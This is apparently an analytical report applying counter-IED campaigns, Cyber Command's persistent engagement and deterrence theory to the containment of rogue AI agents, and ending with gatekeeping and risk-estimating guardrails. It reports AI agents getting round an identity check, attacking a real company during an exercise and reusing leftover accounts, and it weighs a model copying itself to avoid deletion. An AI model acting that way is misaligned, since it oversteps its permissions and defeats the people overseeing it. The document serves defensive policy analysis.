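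Two years later, after another billion dollars of spending, GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) concluded that without goals tied to results, JIEDDO had only a limited basis for dividing money between its three lines of work. JIEDDO's accounts therefore cannot show whether a dollar spent on attacking networks did more good than one spent on defeating devices. The problem persisted under its successor. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) reported that the successor had continued or ended eight of 95 initiatives, which had cost $112.5m in total, without a proper assessment.

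Trends in the number of bombs do not settle the matter either. According to DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (2010), incidents in Iraq fell from nearly 24,000 in 2007 to just over 1,100 in 2010 by the time of the report. In Afghanistan they rose from 2,677 to nearly 10,500 over the same period, as more troops arrived and the fighting increased. In Gilmore's *Various Factors Reduce Roadside Bomb Attacks, General Says* (2008), JIEDDO's then director credited the fall in Iraq to extra troops and Sunni citizen security groups as well as to counter-IED programmes, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

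### Lives saved by armoured vehicles

The evidence on armour is better. From 2007 the Pentagon spent about $45bn on some 27,000 Mine-Resistant Ambush-Protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks with angled undersides that deflect a blast. Many replaced armoured Humvees, which are lighter and much cheaper.

*The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011) followed about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq over 71 months and estimated how a unit's monthly deaths changed when it replaced one type of vehicle with another. The preferred estimates adjust for lasting differences between units and for changes in the fighting over time.

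For infantry, replacing light vehicles with medium ones was probably worth the money. The three preferred estimates of the cost per life saved were $1.1m, $1.8m and $9.1m, while economists commonly value preventing one death at $7.5m.

Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones looked much worse. Over three years, including transport, fuel and repairs, a heavy vehicle cost about $780,000 and a medium one $345,000. Replacing 100 medium vehicles therefore added roughly $1.2m a month to costs, and had to prevent about one more death every six months to be worthwhile. Rohlfs and Sullivan found almost no difference in infantry deaths. They then argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the MRAP, a heavy vehicle, had saved no more lives than medium ones, as Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reported.

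An important limitation of this result is that the heavy vehicles arrived during a relatively calm period, when few bombs went off and armour could save few people. Rohlfs and Sullivan's rough correction for this lowers the cost to between $1.4m and $4.1m per life saved, which would make heavy vehicles a good purchase in a more violent period.

Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, defended the trucks by claiming that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012). The Pentagon had also said that MRAPs saved as many as 40,000 lives, but a senior official later admitted that this was too high, according to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gives the revised minimum as just over 2,000. The total cost was $45bn, or about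 $1.1m per life if MRAPs saved 40,000 lives and about $22m if they saved 2,000.

Carter's figure and the economists' result are compatible, because Carter's figure concerns survival in a given explosion and the economists' result concerns total deaths in a unit. Rohlfs and Sullivan found that some armoured and cavalry units used their new trucks in place of tracked vehicles, which are heavier still, and that deaths in those units rose. A truck can be far safer than a Humvee and still save few lives if it also replaces vehicles that are safer still. In a later reply to critics, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) argued that comparing explosions one by one misses this substitution.

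Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps scientist who had campaigned for MRAPs, raised a different objection. Speaking for himself, he told Breaking Defense that the trucks led to fewer attacks because they forced insurgents to use up their bombs faster and prepare attacks more visibly. If he is right, armour reduced the number of attacks as well as the harm from each one. Rohlfs and Sullivan acknowledge that their estimates leave out any such effect.

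### What happened after the US removed leaders

*‘Targeted Killings’ Are a Drug Dealer’s Best Friend*, an article by the journalist Andrew Cockburn in The Nation, gives second-hand figures from Rex Rivolo, an analyst who joined an intelligence cell at the US command in Baghdad in 2007. Rivolo listed 200 local insurgent leaders whom US forces had killed or captured between June and October of that year. In the 30 days after a leader's removal, attacks rose by 40% within three kilometres of the leader's base and by 20% within five. Successors took over immediately, and they were usually younger, more aggressive and eager to prove themselves. Rivolo told his commander that the strategy was counterproductive.

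Cockburn describes no comparison group, which is a serious weakness because US forces may have gone after leaders in places where violence was already rising. Attacks there might have increased anyway. The list also covered insurgent leaders in general, not only those who ran bomb cells.

Rigterink's study of drone strikes in Pakistan has a stronger design. It compared terrorist groups' behaviour after a strike killed their leader with their behaviour after a strike missed. Whether a missile hits depends a good deal on chance, so the misses provide a reasonable comparison. Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism* reports that groups carried out about 50% to 70% more attacks for three months after a hit. Rigterink attributes the increase to groups losing control of their members when they lose their leader. The increase was larger in centralised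 groups, and the additional attacks often hit civilians, whom leaders tend to avoid attacking.

There is also evidence in favour of removing leaders, though it covers only four cases. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, examined the killing of four Taliban leaders and found that the group became less professional, less successful and more demoralised. This is compatible with Rigterink's finding, because a group can make more attacks but carry them out less well.

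*No Silver Bullets* discusses research by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, who found that a bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology all help a group survive the loss of its leader. It seems that killing or capturing leaders often fails to reduce attacks in the following weeks. This conclusion is less certain for bomb-makers, who may be harder to replace than commanders.

### What carries over to rogue AI agents

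A bomb network depends on a few skilled people, and training a replacement takes time. A rogue AI agent's skills are in its weights, so if it has copied them, deleting one copy leaves the others with all the same skills. If the number of copies grows by a fifth each day, a defender has to remove a sixth of them every day to keep the number steady. If the agent instead runs on a company's model, cutting off its access stops every copy at once, whereas arresting a bomb-maker doesn't stop the whole network.

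An agent that has its own weights still depends on things that can take time to replace, such as accounts and money. Investigators could map the accounts it uses and ask providers to close them, starting with those that would take longest to replace. Investigators would also have to check what the agent could use instead, since Claude Mythos 5 found another way when it could not get a phone number.

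Striking everything at once matters more against AI agents than against people, because one surviving copy of an agent can rebuild the whole operation, while a surviving bomb planter may not know how to build a bomb. Even deleting every copy may not be enough if new ones can find accounts and instructions left behind, as agents did in AISI's tests. Defenders also cannot switch off all cloud computing, just as US forces could not switch off Iraq's phones, because everyone else relies on these services too.

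Rivolo's 40% is not a forecast for AI agents, because copies with the same goals have no obvious reason to become more aggressive after one of them disappears, and closing an account doesn't kill anyone whose relatives might seek revenge. An agent might still put more effort into hiding, as the terrorist groups did. Defenders would also need to decide in advance what to count, such as running copies or new victims per day. Otherwise, like JIEDDO, they could work for years without being able to tell whether they had helped.

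### How much agency prevention needs

Prevention requires the defender to choose actions that nobody listed beforehand. JIEDDO could write down the general steps, but not which supplier to arrest in a particular town or whether to wait another week for the rest of the cell.

The defender must also respond to what the opponent does during the event. The network replaces people, hunts for informers and changes its methods, so a fixed list of targets soon becomes less useful.

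Whether defenders must act faster than people can decide depends on how quickly the opponent recovers. Bomb networks recovered over days or months, so people with aircraft, databases and laboratories could keep up, though they did not always succeed. People could probably also handle a rogue agent with a few copies in known places. If the agent replaces lost copies within minutes, defenders have good reason to use an AI agent to find the new ones. People could still decide which accounts and machines the defending agent may shut down, as long as they decide before the search begins.

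## Operating inside adversary networks: US Cyber Command since 2018

US Cyber Command, which the Pentagon created in 2010, is the part of the American military that operates in computer networks. Since 2018 it has tried to stop foreign hackers before they reach American targets. This is prevention, like the raids on bomb-makers in Iraq, but most of the hackers are somewhere American forces can't raid. That makes Cyber Command a closer model than the raids for pursuing a rogue AI agent, because defenders would also have to find and stop the agent on computers that often belong to somebody else.

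### From waiting to "defending forward"

The Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy told the armed forces to "be prepared" to defend the country. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* points out that the next strategy dropped those two words. In its *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary* (2018), the Pentagon instead promised to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict, such as spying and theft. A fact sheet quoted by Lawfare described this as confronting threats before they reach US networks.

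Suppose a foreign intelligence service rents a server to send infected emails to American power companies. A defender can wait for the emails, block the ones it catches, and clean up after the rest. Instead of waiting, it may break into the server, copy the malicious software, warn the companies on the target list, or wipe the machine.

Persistent engagement, a companion idea to defending forward, concerns how often the defender acts rather than where. U.S. Cyber Command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* (2018), known as the Command Vision, set out the Command's aims, which were to keep the initiative, create friction for adversaries, make them devote more resources to their own defence, and weaken their belief that attacking the United States benefits them. General Paul Nakasone, who led the Command at the time, argued in an NDU Press article (2019) that a force in constant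 operation is much more likely to disrupt plots than one confined to sporadic reconnaissance.

Observers disagree about how new this was. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy* called defending forward an easier-to-understand version of a mission the Pentagon already had in 2015. Practice probably changed more than the wording did, because in 2018 the military also gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity.

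### Why threats seemed not to work

Much of the case for constant operations comes from the American scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argued that the United States was relying on a strategy, deterrence, that did not fit the way networks work.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. It suits nuclear weapons because a nuclear attack would be rare and unmistakable, so a government can say in advance how it would respond. Fischerkeller (2023), in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, writes that security under deterrence depends on what the adversary thinks.

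Networks differ in two ways. Rival states' computers are always connected, so contact is constant and there is no quiet period for a threat to preserve. Most hostile acts are also too small to justify a war. No government could credibly threaten to bomb a country for copying one set of engineering drawings, though thousands of such thefts may shift the balance of power. Fischerkeller describes these campaigns as faits accomplis, in which the attacker has made its gain before the victim considers a response.

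The two scholars concluded that a state should compete by running its own operations. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, summarises this approach as staying in persistent contact with the opponent instead of avoiding contact, and using cyber operations instead of threatening force.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist, replied in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) that there was no need to choose between deterrence and offensive operations, because the operations can reinforce deterrence. For rogue agents, the more useful part of the argument is that disruption doesn't depend on the opponent being afraid, since wiping a server has the same immediate effect whether its user is an officer or a program.

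### Hunting on partners' networks

In a hunt-forward mission, a foreign government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders. The team works with the host's staff. The host learns who is in its systems and can remove them, and the Americans see tools that the same intruders may later use against the United States.

The missions have become more frequent. A commander told a conference that there were about five in 2018 and 22 in 2023, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year*. In the latest official figures, Rudd (2026), who now leads the Command, reports more than two dozen missions in 2025 and more than a hundred deployments to over 30 countries in recent years (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

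The Command often publishes the malicious software it finds on these missions, so that security companies can analyse it and owners of other networks can search for it. This also lets outsiders check part of the Command's work. According to SecurityWeek, an earlier head of the Command testified that the missions had led to the release of more than 90 samples. An intruder whose tools are public has to replace them or risk detection. Rudd adds that the releases have made internet users safer and frustrated authoritarian regimes' operations. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for either effect.

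### The operation against the Internet Research Agency

The best-known disruption abroad was against the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential election. The Washington Post reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had blocked the company's internet access on the day of the congressional elections in November 2018. (The Command reportedly also disrupted TrickBot, a criminal network of hijacked computers, before the 2020 election.)

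Nye writes that American officials acknowledged in 2019 that US operations had stopped Russian disruption of the 2018 election. The company plausibly went offline, since the operators could observe that. It is much harder to show that this stopped any disruption, because the public doesn't know what the company had planned for that day, and its staff had already had months to post. The company would also have kept its employees, budget and false accounts after losing its connection for a day.

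### Escalation, allies and missing measures

Critics worry that constant operations will provoke more of the attacks they are supposed to prevent. Healey, in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, accepts the Command Vision's account of cyber conflict and its operating model, but warns of a conflict without end. Part of the danger is that a state finding American hackers in its networks can't easily tell whether they are watching for attacks or preparing one, so it may break into American networks in return. Ben Buchanan wrote a book on this problem, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

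Supporters reply that rival states tacitly keep their operations below the level of war because none of them wants a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this "agreed competition", and *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019) discusses the idea. Fischerkeller and Harknett later wrote a book with Emily Goldman, which predicted that real cyber warfare would be rare. A reviewer in War on the Rocks judged that this prediction had so far held up in the war in Ukraine, but thought the book was weaker on what governments should do.

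The reply covers only operations below the level of war, and the Pentagon's ambitions have grown. Its top civilian official for cyber policy said in September 2026 that cyber operations were now an integrated tool of warfare and not only a means of countering other hackers, according to *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026). President Trump and others have said a cyberattack caused power cuts during the US operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, although experts told Otto's publication that the physical attacks alone could explain them. An adversary that expects intrusions to precede an armed attack has more reason to treat each intrusion as a warning.

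Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, has argued that these operations can cause problems with allies. Hackers rent or hijack computers in third countries, so an attack on the United States may come from a server in Germany. The German authorities may not know about the server, or they may be watching it for an investigation of their own, which an American operation could ruin.

Hunt-forward missions show that a government can often get permission by asking. Nakasone described them as popular with a range of countries, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command's Hunt Forward Operations Popular With Partner Nations, Nakasone Says*. But permission to search a ministry's network doesn't cover wiping a private company's server in the same country. Smeets has proposed that NATO members agree in advance on how to handle such cases. This seems sensible, since there may be no time to negotiate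 during an attack.

The weakest point is measurement, as it was for JIEDDO. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) counts missions, including defensive work and support for other forces, but not how many attacks failed as a result. Soesanto complains in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* that cyber deterrence researchers have lacked access to operational data.

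Officials can fairly answer that adversaries would learn from published results which operations worked. But officials could still measure, at least in private, how long each group takes to resume its attacks. Suppose a group can carry out 20 attacks a year and Cyber Command disrupts it three times. If the group needs a month to rebuild each time, it loses a quarter of the year and manages about 15 attacks. If it needs only a day, it manages almost 20 despite the same three disruptions.

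Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, told Congress that two Chinese state-sponsored groups had remained in American infrastructure even after they were discovered, and she called China's intent "undeterred". Eight years of persistent engagement have therefore not convinced China that such intrusions are not worth the effort, which was one of the Vision's aims. This does not prove that the US operations failed, because there might have been more intrusions without them.

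### The doctrine in 2026

Documents from three administrations now support the approach. Under President Biden, the Department of Defense said in its *DoD 2023 Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) that it had conducted a significant number of operations through defending forward. The White House published its *Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that the strategy's first pillar, "Shape Adversary Behavior", puts additional emphasis on offensive operations. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless finds in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Erica Lonergan, in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, also sees continuity with the 2018 shift.

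Rudd says the new strategy gives the Command more operational latitude. Sutton testified in April that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient" and that her office was writing a new departmental strategy, in line with the National Security Strategy of 2025 and the National Defense Strategy of 2026. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 September that the departmental strategy had not yet appeared. The White House has also authorised vetted companies to act against foreign cybercriminals. *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026) observes that more governments are lowering their threshold for offensive operations.

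Cyber Command is short of people. Sutton said in September that demand for cyber operations far exceeded supply, and Rudd calls the current force "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* casts doubt on whether the Command can support a war and step up separate disruption campaigns at the same time. A search for a rogue agent would compete for the same staff.

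### What a rogue agent has in common with a hacking group

Defending forward assumes an adversary with a location, an organisation and habits. A rogue agent has some of each.

A rogue AI agent must run on physical computers, but it may not stay on the same ones. The Internet Research Agency had an office, and cutting its internet connection stopped everyone inside. An agent with a copy of its own weights could be running on rented machines in several countries at once. Many of these machines would probably belong to ordinary cloud companies in the United States or allied countries, and asking the company to switch off a machine is quicker and safer than breaking into it. Defending forward is most useful where the machine's owner refuses, cannot be found or is hostile. An agent without a copy of its weights is even easier to stop, because the company that serves its model can cut it off.

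According to MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*, the head of the FBI's cyber division said that every adversary depends on "people, structure, tools, and money". A rogue agent needs tools and money, and may hire people, but it mostly lacks an organisation. It has no officers to arrest, no headquarters whose loss would leave the rest without orders, and no officials to decide that attacking the United States has become too expensive. Friction could still hinder it, since computing power used for hiding is not available for anything else.

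Human hackers reuse tools and servers because replacing them takes work, so publishing their malicious software hurts them. An AI agent that can write new software in minutes would lose much less. But copies of one model may behave alike, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked the same real company in all four of its runs. Investigators who learn how one copy finds servers or creates accounts might therefore recognise others, at least until the copies change their methods.

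Hunt-forward missions transfer better to rogue AI agents than disruption does, because the network's owner wants the intruder gone. But they cover few networks. By late 2023 the Command had conducted 55 missions on more than 75 networks, or about 1.4 networks per mission. At 25 missions a year, searching 1,000 networks would take nearly 30 years. Teams could instead search a few networks closely and publish the signs of intrusion they found, so that other owners could search their own. This works only if those signs stay valid long enough for other owners to use them.

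### How much agency these operations need

Hunting and disruption both require the defender to choose actions that nobody listed beforehand. An automated scan can find known malware, and a hunt team looks for what the scan misses. An operator who disrupts a server abroad has to find a way in and work out what else will fail when the server goes down.

Operations differ more in how much they require operators to respond to the opponent's moves. Blocking one company's connection for a day probably took little improvisation once the operators had access. During a hunt, however, intruders who notice the search may delete traces, pause their activity or switch to another way in, and the team has to adapt.

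States' campaigns last for months or years, so people have been fast enough for most of this work. AI already helps with it. Rudd describes pilot projects with operational effects, Sutton wants to automate lower-risk tasks, and the FBI is deploying agentic AI subject to human review, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. Against a rogue agent that moves within minutes, people would have to approve actions in advance. They could approve only reversible ones, such as freezing a rented machine that shows agreed signs of the agent, and let an AI system carry them out. Wiping a machine, or interfering with one that a hospital or an ally depends on, could still require a person's approval at the time.

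## Whether a rogue agent can be deterred

Raids on bomb-makers and operations in foreign networks are meant to stop attackers who have already decided to attack, while deterrence is meant to change that decision. If deterrence worked on rogue AI agents, it would save defenders the expense of tracking them down after a break-in. But threats work on people partly because people have money, freedom and lives to lose, and a program may have none of these.

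### Denial and punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with a penalty afterwards, even if the attack succeeds.

NATO relied on both denial and punishment during the Cold War, when Soviet ground forces in Europe were much stronger than its own. Stationing more troops there was denial, because it made an invasion less likely to succeed. The American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons was punishment. Yamashita compares the two in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. An attacker can be fairly sure that a defending army will fight, and can estimate the losses. Nuclear retaliation would do far more damage, but the attacker may doubt that an American president would risk American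 cities to carry it out. Snyder did not consider the distinction absolute, since an army that blocks an invasion also inflicts losses on the invader.

In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to connect deterrence with defence, which writers on strategy had tended to treat separately. Deterrence aims to change an opponent's intentions and defence aims to limit its capabilities, but one measure can do both. An identity check at a cloud company keeps out an agent that tries to rent a server and may lead another to conclude that trying is pointless.

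### When an attempt is worthwhile

Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, breaks the attacker's decision into four parts: the gain, the chance of achieving it, the cost the defender would impose, and the chance that the defender really would impose it. Adding the attacker's own expenses and the value of doing nothing gives a condition for going ahead:

pB − qC − K > S

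- p is the chance of success and B is the gain from it;
- q is the chance of punishment and C is its cost to the attacker;
- K is the cost of trying;
- S is the value of not trying.

Suppose B is 100, p is 0.3, q is 0.5, C is 20, K is 5 and S is 10. The attempt is worth 30 − 10 − 5 = 15, which is more than 10, so the agent goes ahead. The table shows what happens for a different defender or agent.

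| Change | Value of trying | Value of not trying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | The agent tries |
| Chance of success halved to 0.15 | 0 | 10 | Deterred |
| Cost of punishment doubled to 40 | 5 | 10 | Deterred |
| Agent does not mind the punishment (C = 0) | 25 | 10 | The agent tries, unless p falls below 0.15 |
| Agent does not mind the punishment and has nothing to lose (C = 0, S = 0) | 25 | 0 | The agent tries, unless p falls below 0.05 |

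Nobody knows these values for a real agent, but the condition shows what a defender could try to change. An older formula by Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, assumes that an attacker who meets retaliation gains nothing. Treating the chances of success and punishment separately suits software better, because an agent may steal computing power and lose something else later, or fail without anyone noticing.

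Denial is a weak deterrent when attempts take few resources. Glaser points out that an attacker who expects to fail may still try in that case, and that cyberattacks take almost no resources. An agent with a 5% chance of success at each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. As a partial solution, Glaser suggests combining denial with punishment. Against an AI agent, a cloud company could close every linked account after one failed identity check, so that the agent has to replace them after each failure.

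### Three views on deterring AI systems

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful rogue AI. They work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable, uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may stop working.

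The argument against deterrence is brief and almost entirely about punishment. An agent that plans well enough to obtain its own computing power would presumably also estimate its chances of success, so deterrence by denial, which works by lowering those chances, might still influence it.

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, and his argument has two parts. First, good security engineering can remove the attacks that are certain to work, leaving an AI system with only uncertain ones, such as persuading people. For example, a power station could have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. A takeover that depends on many uncertain steps is harder to plan and less likely to succeed.

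The second part concerns whether the threat of a shutdown is credible. A government might hesitate to shut down networks or power to contain a rogue AI if people would then go without food or medicine. Secure supplies make a shutdown less harmful, so an AI system has more reason to expect the government to order one. Gruetzemacher limits this claim to systems that deliberately work against human control, and he has no experiment showing that any AI system responds this way.

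*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems something to lose. It describes the relationship between people and a capable AI with different goals as a prisoner's dilemma. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 points instead of 3,000.

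The law makes this worse, in their view, because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system that does not do what the company wants, and a system that expects this has little more to fear from a legal penalty. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right as the systems became more capable.

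Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI system might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more would make peace worth more than a single victory. This raises S in the condition above. Owning property also makes punishment possible, since a court can take the property away.

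They acknowledge that even with these rights, each side might attack because it expects the other to, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade. In one of their examples, a war with even odds destroys a fifth of all resources, so each side can expect 40% of them from fighting and would do better with an equal split. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, it would have no reason to accept a split. An AI might use its wealth to become that powerful, so they suggest making its rights conditional on not increasing its ability to harm people.

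### An agent that expects to be replaced soon

Suppose a developer plans to delete a model next week, and the model could try to copy itself elsewhere. If the model cares only about survival, it gains nothing by not trying, and threatening to delete it won't deter it, because it will be deleted anyway. In this case, which is the last row of the table, Generous and colleagues' doubts are well founded, at least about punishment.

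Denial could still work, but the defender would have to cut the agent's chance of success from 0.3 to below 0.05. In the original example, halving it was enough. Gruetzemacher himself says that systems that know they will be replaced may take significant risks.

To deter this agent, Salib and Goldstein's proposal would have to make not trying worth at least 25 to it. If the agent became more capable and its chance of success rose to 0.6, the figure would be 55. Future trade is worth little to a system that will not exist next week, unless its money can still serve its goal, for example by funding research it was trying to advance. Storing the model's weights instead of deleting them would be a cheaper offer. Either offer works only if the model believes it, and a developer that wants to replace the model without resistance has a reason to make promises it won't keep.

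### An agent fixed on a narrow task

The agents in the incidents of summer 2026 were trying to finish a cybersecurity exercise. For such an agent, B is the value of finishing the task, and a fine or public anger matters to it only if it interferes with that. The ordinary legal consequences of hacking evidently did not stop Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a company it had identified as real. This is only weak evidence that threats fail, since nobody had threatened the model.

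Gruetzemacher's argument is about a system planning to take over, so a country's food reserves would make no difference to an agent looking for a hidden file. A barrier would matter more, but it might only divert the agent, as a phone number requirement did with Claude Mythos 5. Property rights would also not help much, because the agent has no long-term plans that might require future trade.

A more promising approach is to make the legitimate route more attractive, which raises S. Testers could make sure every task has a legitimate solution and give credit to an agent that reports it cannot find one. This would not be enough on its own, since faulty instructions explained only some of the misconduct in AISI's tests.

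Norms may help as well. Anthropic's internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, which looks more like following a rule learned in training than weighing the risk of punishment. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four ways to prevent harm, which are punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, and Salib and Goldstein's trade is a form of it. However, teaching a model norms is part of alignment, and a defender facing someone else's agent cannot rely on that agent having learned them.

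### Why punishment asks more of the defender

Punishing an attacker requires knowing who it is, which Glaser thinks is easier than many experts assume when the attacker is a state. A government that uses a cyberattack to force concessions has to say what it wants, and so reveals itself. But he accepts that identifying the attacker is still difficult in cases of spying and data theft. An agent quietly taking computing power would be closer to these cases, because it would have no demands to make.

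Blaming the wrong party for an attack could be dangerous. Glaser warns that a third party could attack the United States while it was in a crisis with another country, and that the United States would probably blame that country. A rogue agent running on servers there might cause the same confusion and lead the United States to retaliate against a government that had nothing to do with the attack.

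Deterrence by denial avoids most of these difficulties because it is a by-product of protection, which works whoever the attacker is. Unlike a threat of punishment, an identity check still keeps some attackers out even if it deters nobody. The check also does not need anyone to make decisions during the attack. Punishment requires people, perhaps with AI tools, to identify the attacker, work out what it values and judge whether retaliation is wise.

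Deterrence by denial works only if the opponent knows about the defence, which conflicts with keeping the defence secret. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI systems on public descriptions of how defenders detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to handing an adversary the war plans. Defenders could publicise measures that work even when an opponent knows about them, such as offline backups and physical shutdown switches, and keep secret how their monitoring recognises an agent.

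### Deterring developers and states

AI developers are much easier to deter than a rogue agent. A company can be located, and it has assets to lose and managers who want to avoid lawsuits. Legal scholars have therefore proposed making developers pay damages, including punitive damages, for the harm their systems cause.

Suppose that extra security costs $20m and lowers the chance of a $10bn disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The security reduces the expected harm by $50m, so a company that would have to pay for all of the harm should buy it. A company with only $1bn to lose would reduce its own expected loss by $5m, and may decide not to buy it. A government might then have to require the security directly.

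Salib and Goldstein would welcome such laws but expect that rules holding only people accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. They are right about an agent that has already escaped, because suing its developer doesn't change what the agent gains from its next attack. But liability can make an escape less likely. It could also tempt companies to hide incidents, so companies that report quickly should face lower penalties.

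States are harder to sue, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers will deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that loses control of a very powerful AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could dominate its rivals, so the rivals have a reason to act either way. They could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage the AI's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and later bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think projects could not easily escape this threat. For instance, building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

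If the threat worked, it would discourage the projects most likely to produce rogue agents. But secret sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault gives a government no reason to stop. Open attacks make the threat clearer but carry a greater risk of war. Generous and colleagues point out that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, or how far an attack on a data centre would escalate a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on these steps in advance, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

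They do not extend this threat to terrorists, whom they consider less predictable than states. Against terrorists, they recommend restricting capabilities by tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights and preventing misuse of AI services. The same reasoning applies to a rogue agent whose goals nobody knows, since a defender can limit what the agent obtains without knowing which losses would deter it.

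## Denying access to computing power, money, identity and synthetic DNA

A rogue AI agent usually has to get its computing power, money and credentials from businesses, which can refuse to serve it. Refusal is a form of protection and may also deter some attempts.

The best places to deny an attacker access are chokepoints, which are services that the attacker must use and that few providers control. A gatekeeper is a person, rule or program that approves or refuses each request at a chokepoint. Cloud companies, payment firms and organisations that issue proofs of identity control most of what an agent needs to keep running. An agent can run without synthetic DNA, but one that tried to make a dangerous virus would probably have to order some from a company that makes it.

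### How a gatekeeper decides

Suppose a new customer asks a cloud company for 50 servers with AI chips. The decision has six steps:

1. Request: the customer states what it wants and for how long.
2. Evidence: the company collects facts that are hard to invent, such as an identity document and the history of the payment card.
3. Estimated risk: a program or an employee turns the evidence into a probability that the request will lead to harm.
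4. Threshold: the company compares this probability with a limit that it set beforehand.
5. Decision: below the limit, the customer gets the servers. Above it, the company refuses or passes the request to a human reviewer, who may ask for more evidence.
6. Record: the company stores the refusal and, ideally, shares it with other gatekeepers.

The right threshold for refusing a customer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If serving a rogue agent causes $1m of harm on average, and turning away an honest customer costs $500, refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that the customer is a rogue agent is above about one in 2,000. For a DNA order that could start an epidemic, the threshold should be far lower.

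A cloud company pays the $500 itself, while most of the $1m falls on other people, so left alone it will probably accept more risk than society would want. This is the main argument for requiring checks by law.

### Scientist AI as a gatekeeper

Estimating the risk is the hardest step when the applicant is clever. Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025, would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. A program would then block the action if the probability was above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Scientist AI forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding software compares the forecast with limits that people set in advance.

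Scientist AI, the 2025 proposal, should weigh every plausible explanation for an agent's request, while an ordinary filter may settle on one. For example, an agent that asks to copy a large file to an outside server may be making a routine backup or copying its own weights. If both explanations fit the evidence equally well, an ordinary filter may assume the file is a backup and report almost no risk. Scientist AI should treat the two explanations as equally likely and report a risk of nearly 50%. It should also consider every plausible reading of an ambiguous safety rule.

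*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the design more precise. Its guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, because some harm might happen anyway. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the risk is 1% when the system does nothing and 3% when it acts, the odds roughly triple. The difference is about 1.1 in natural logarithms, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the action. If acting raised the risk only to 1.5%, the difference would be about 0.4 and the action could go ahead.

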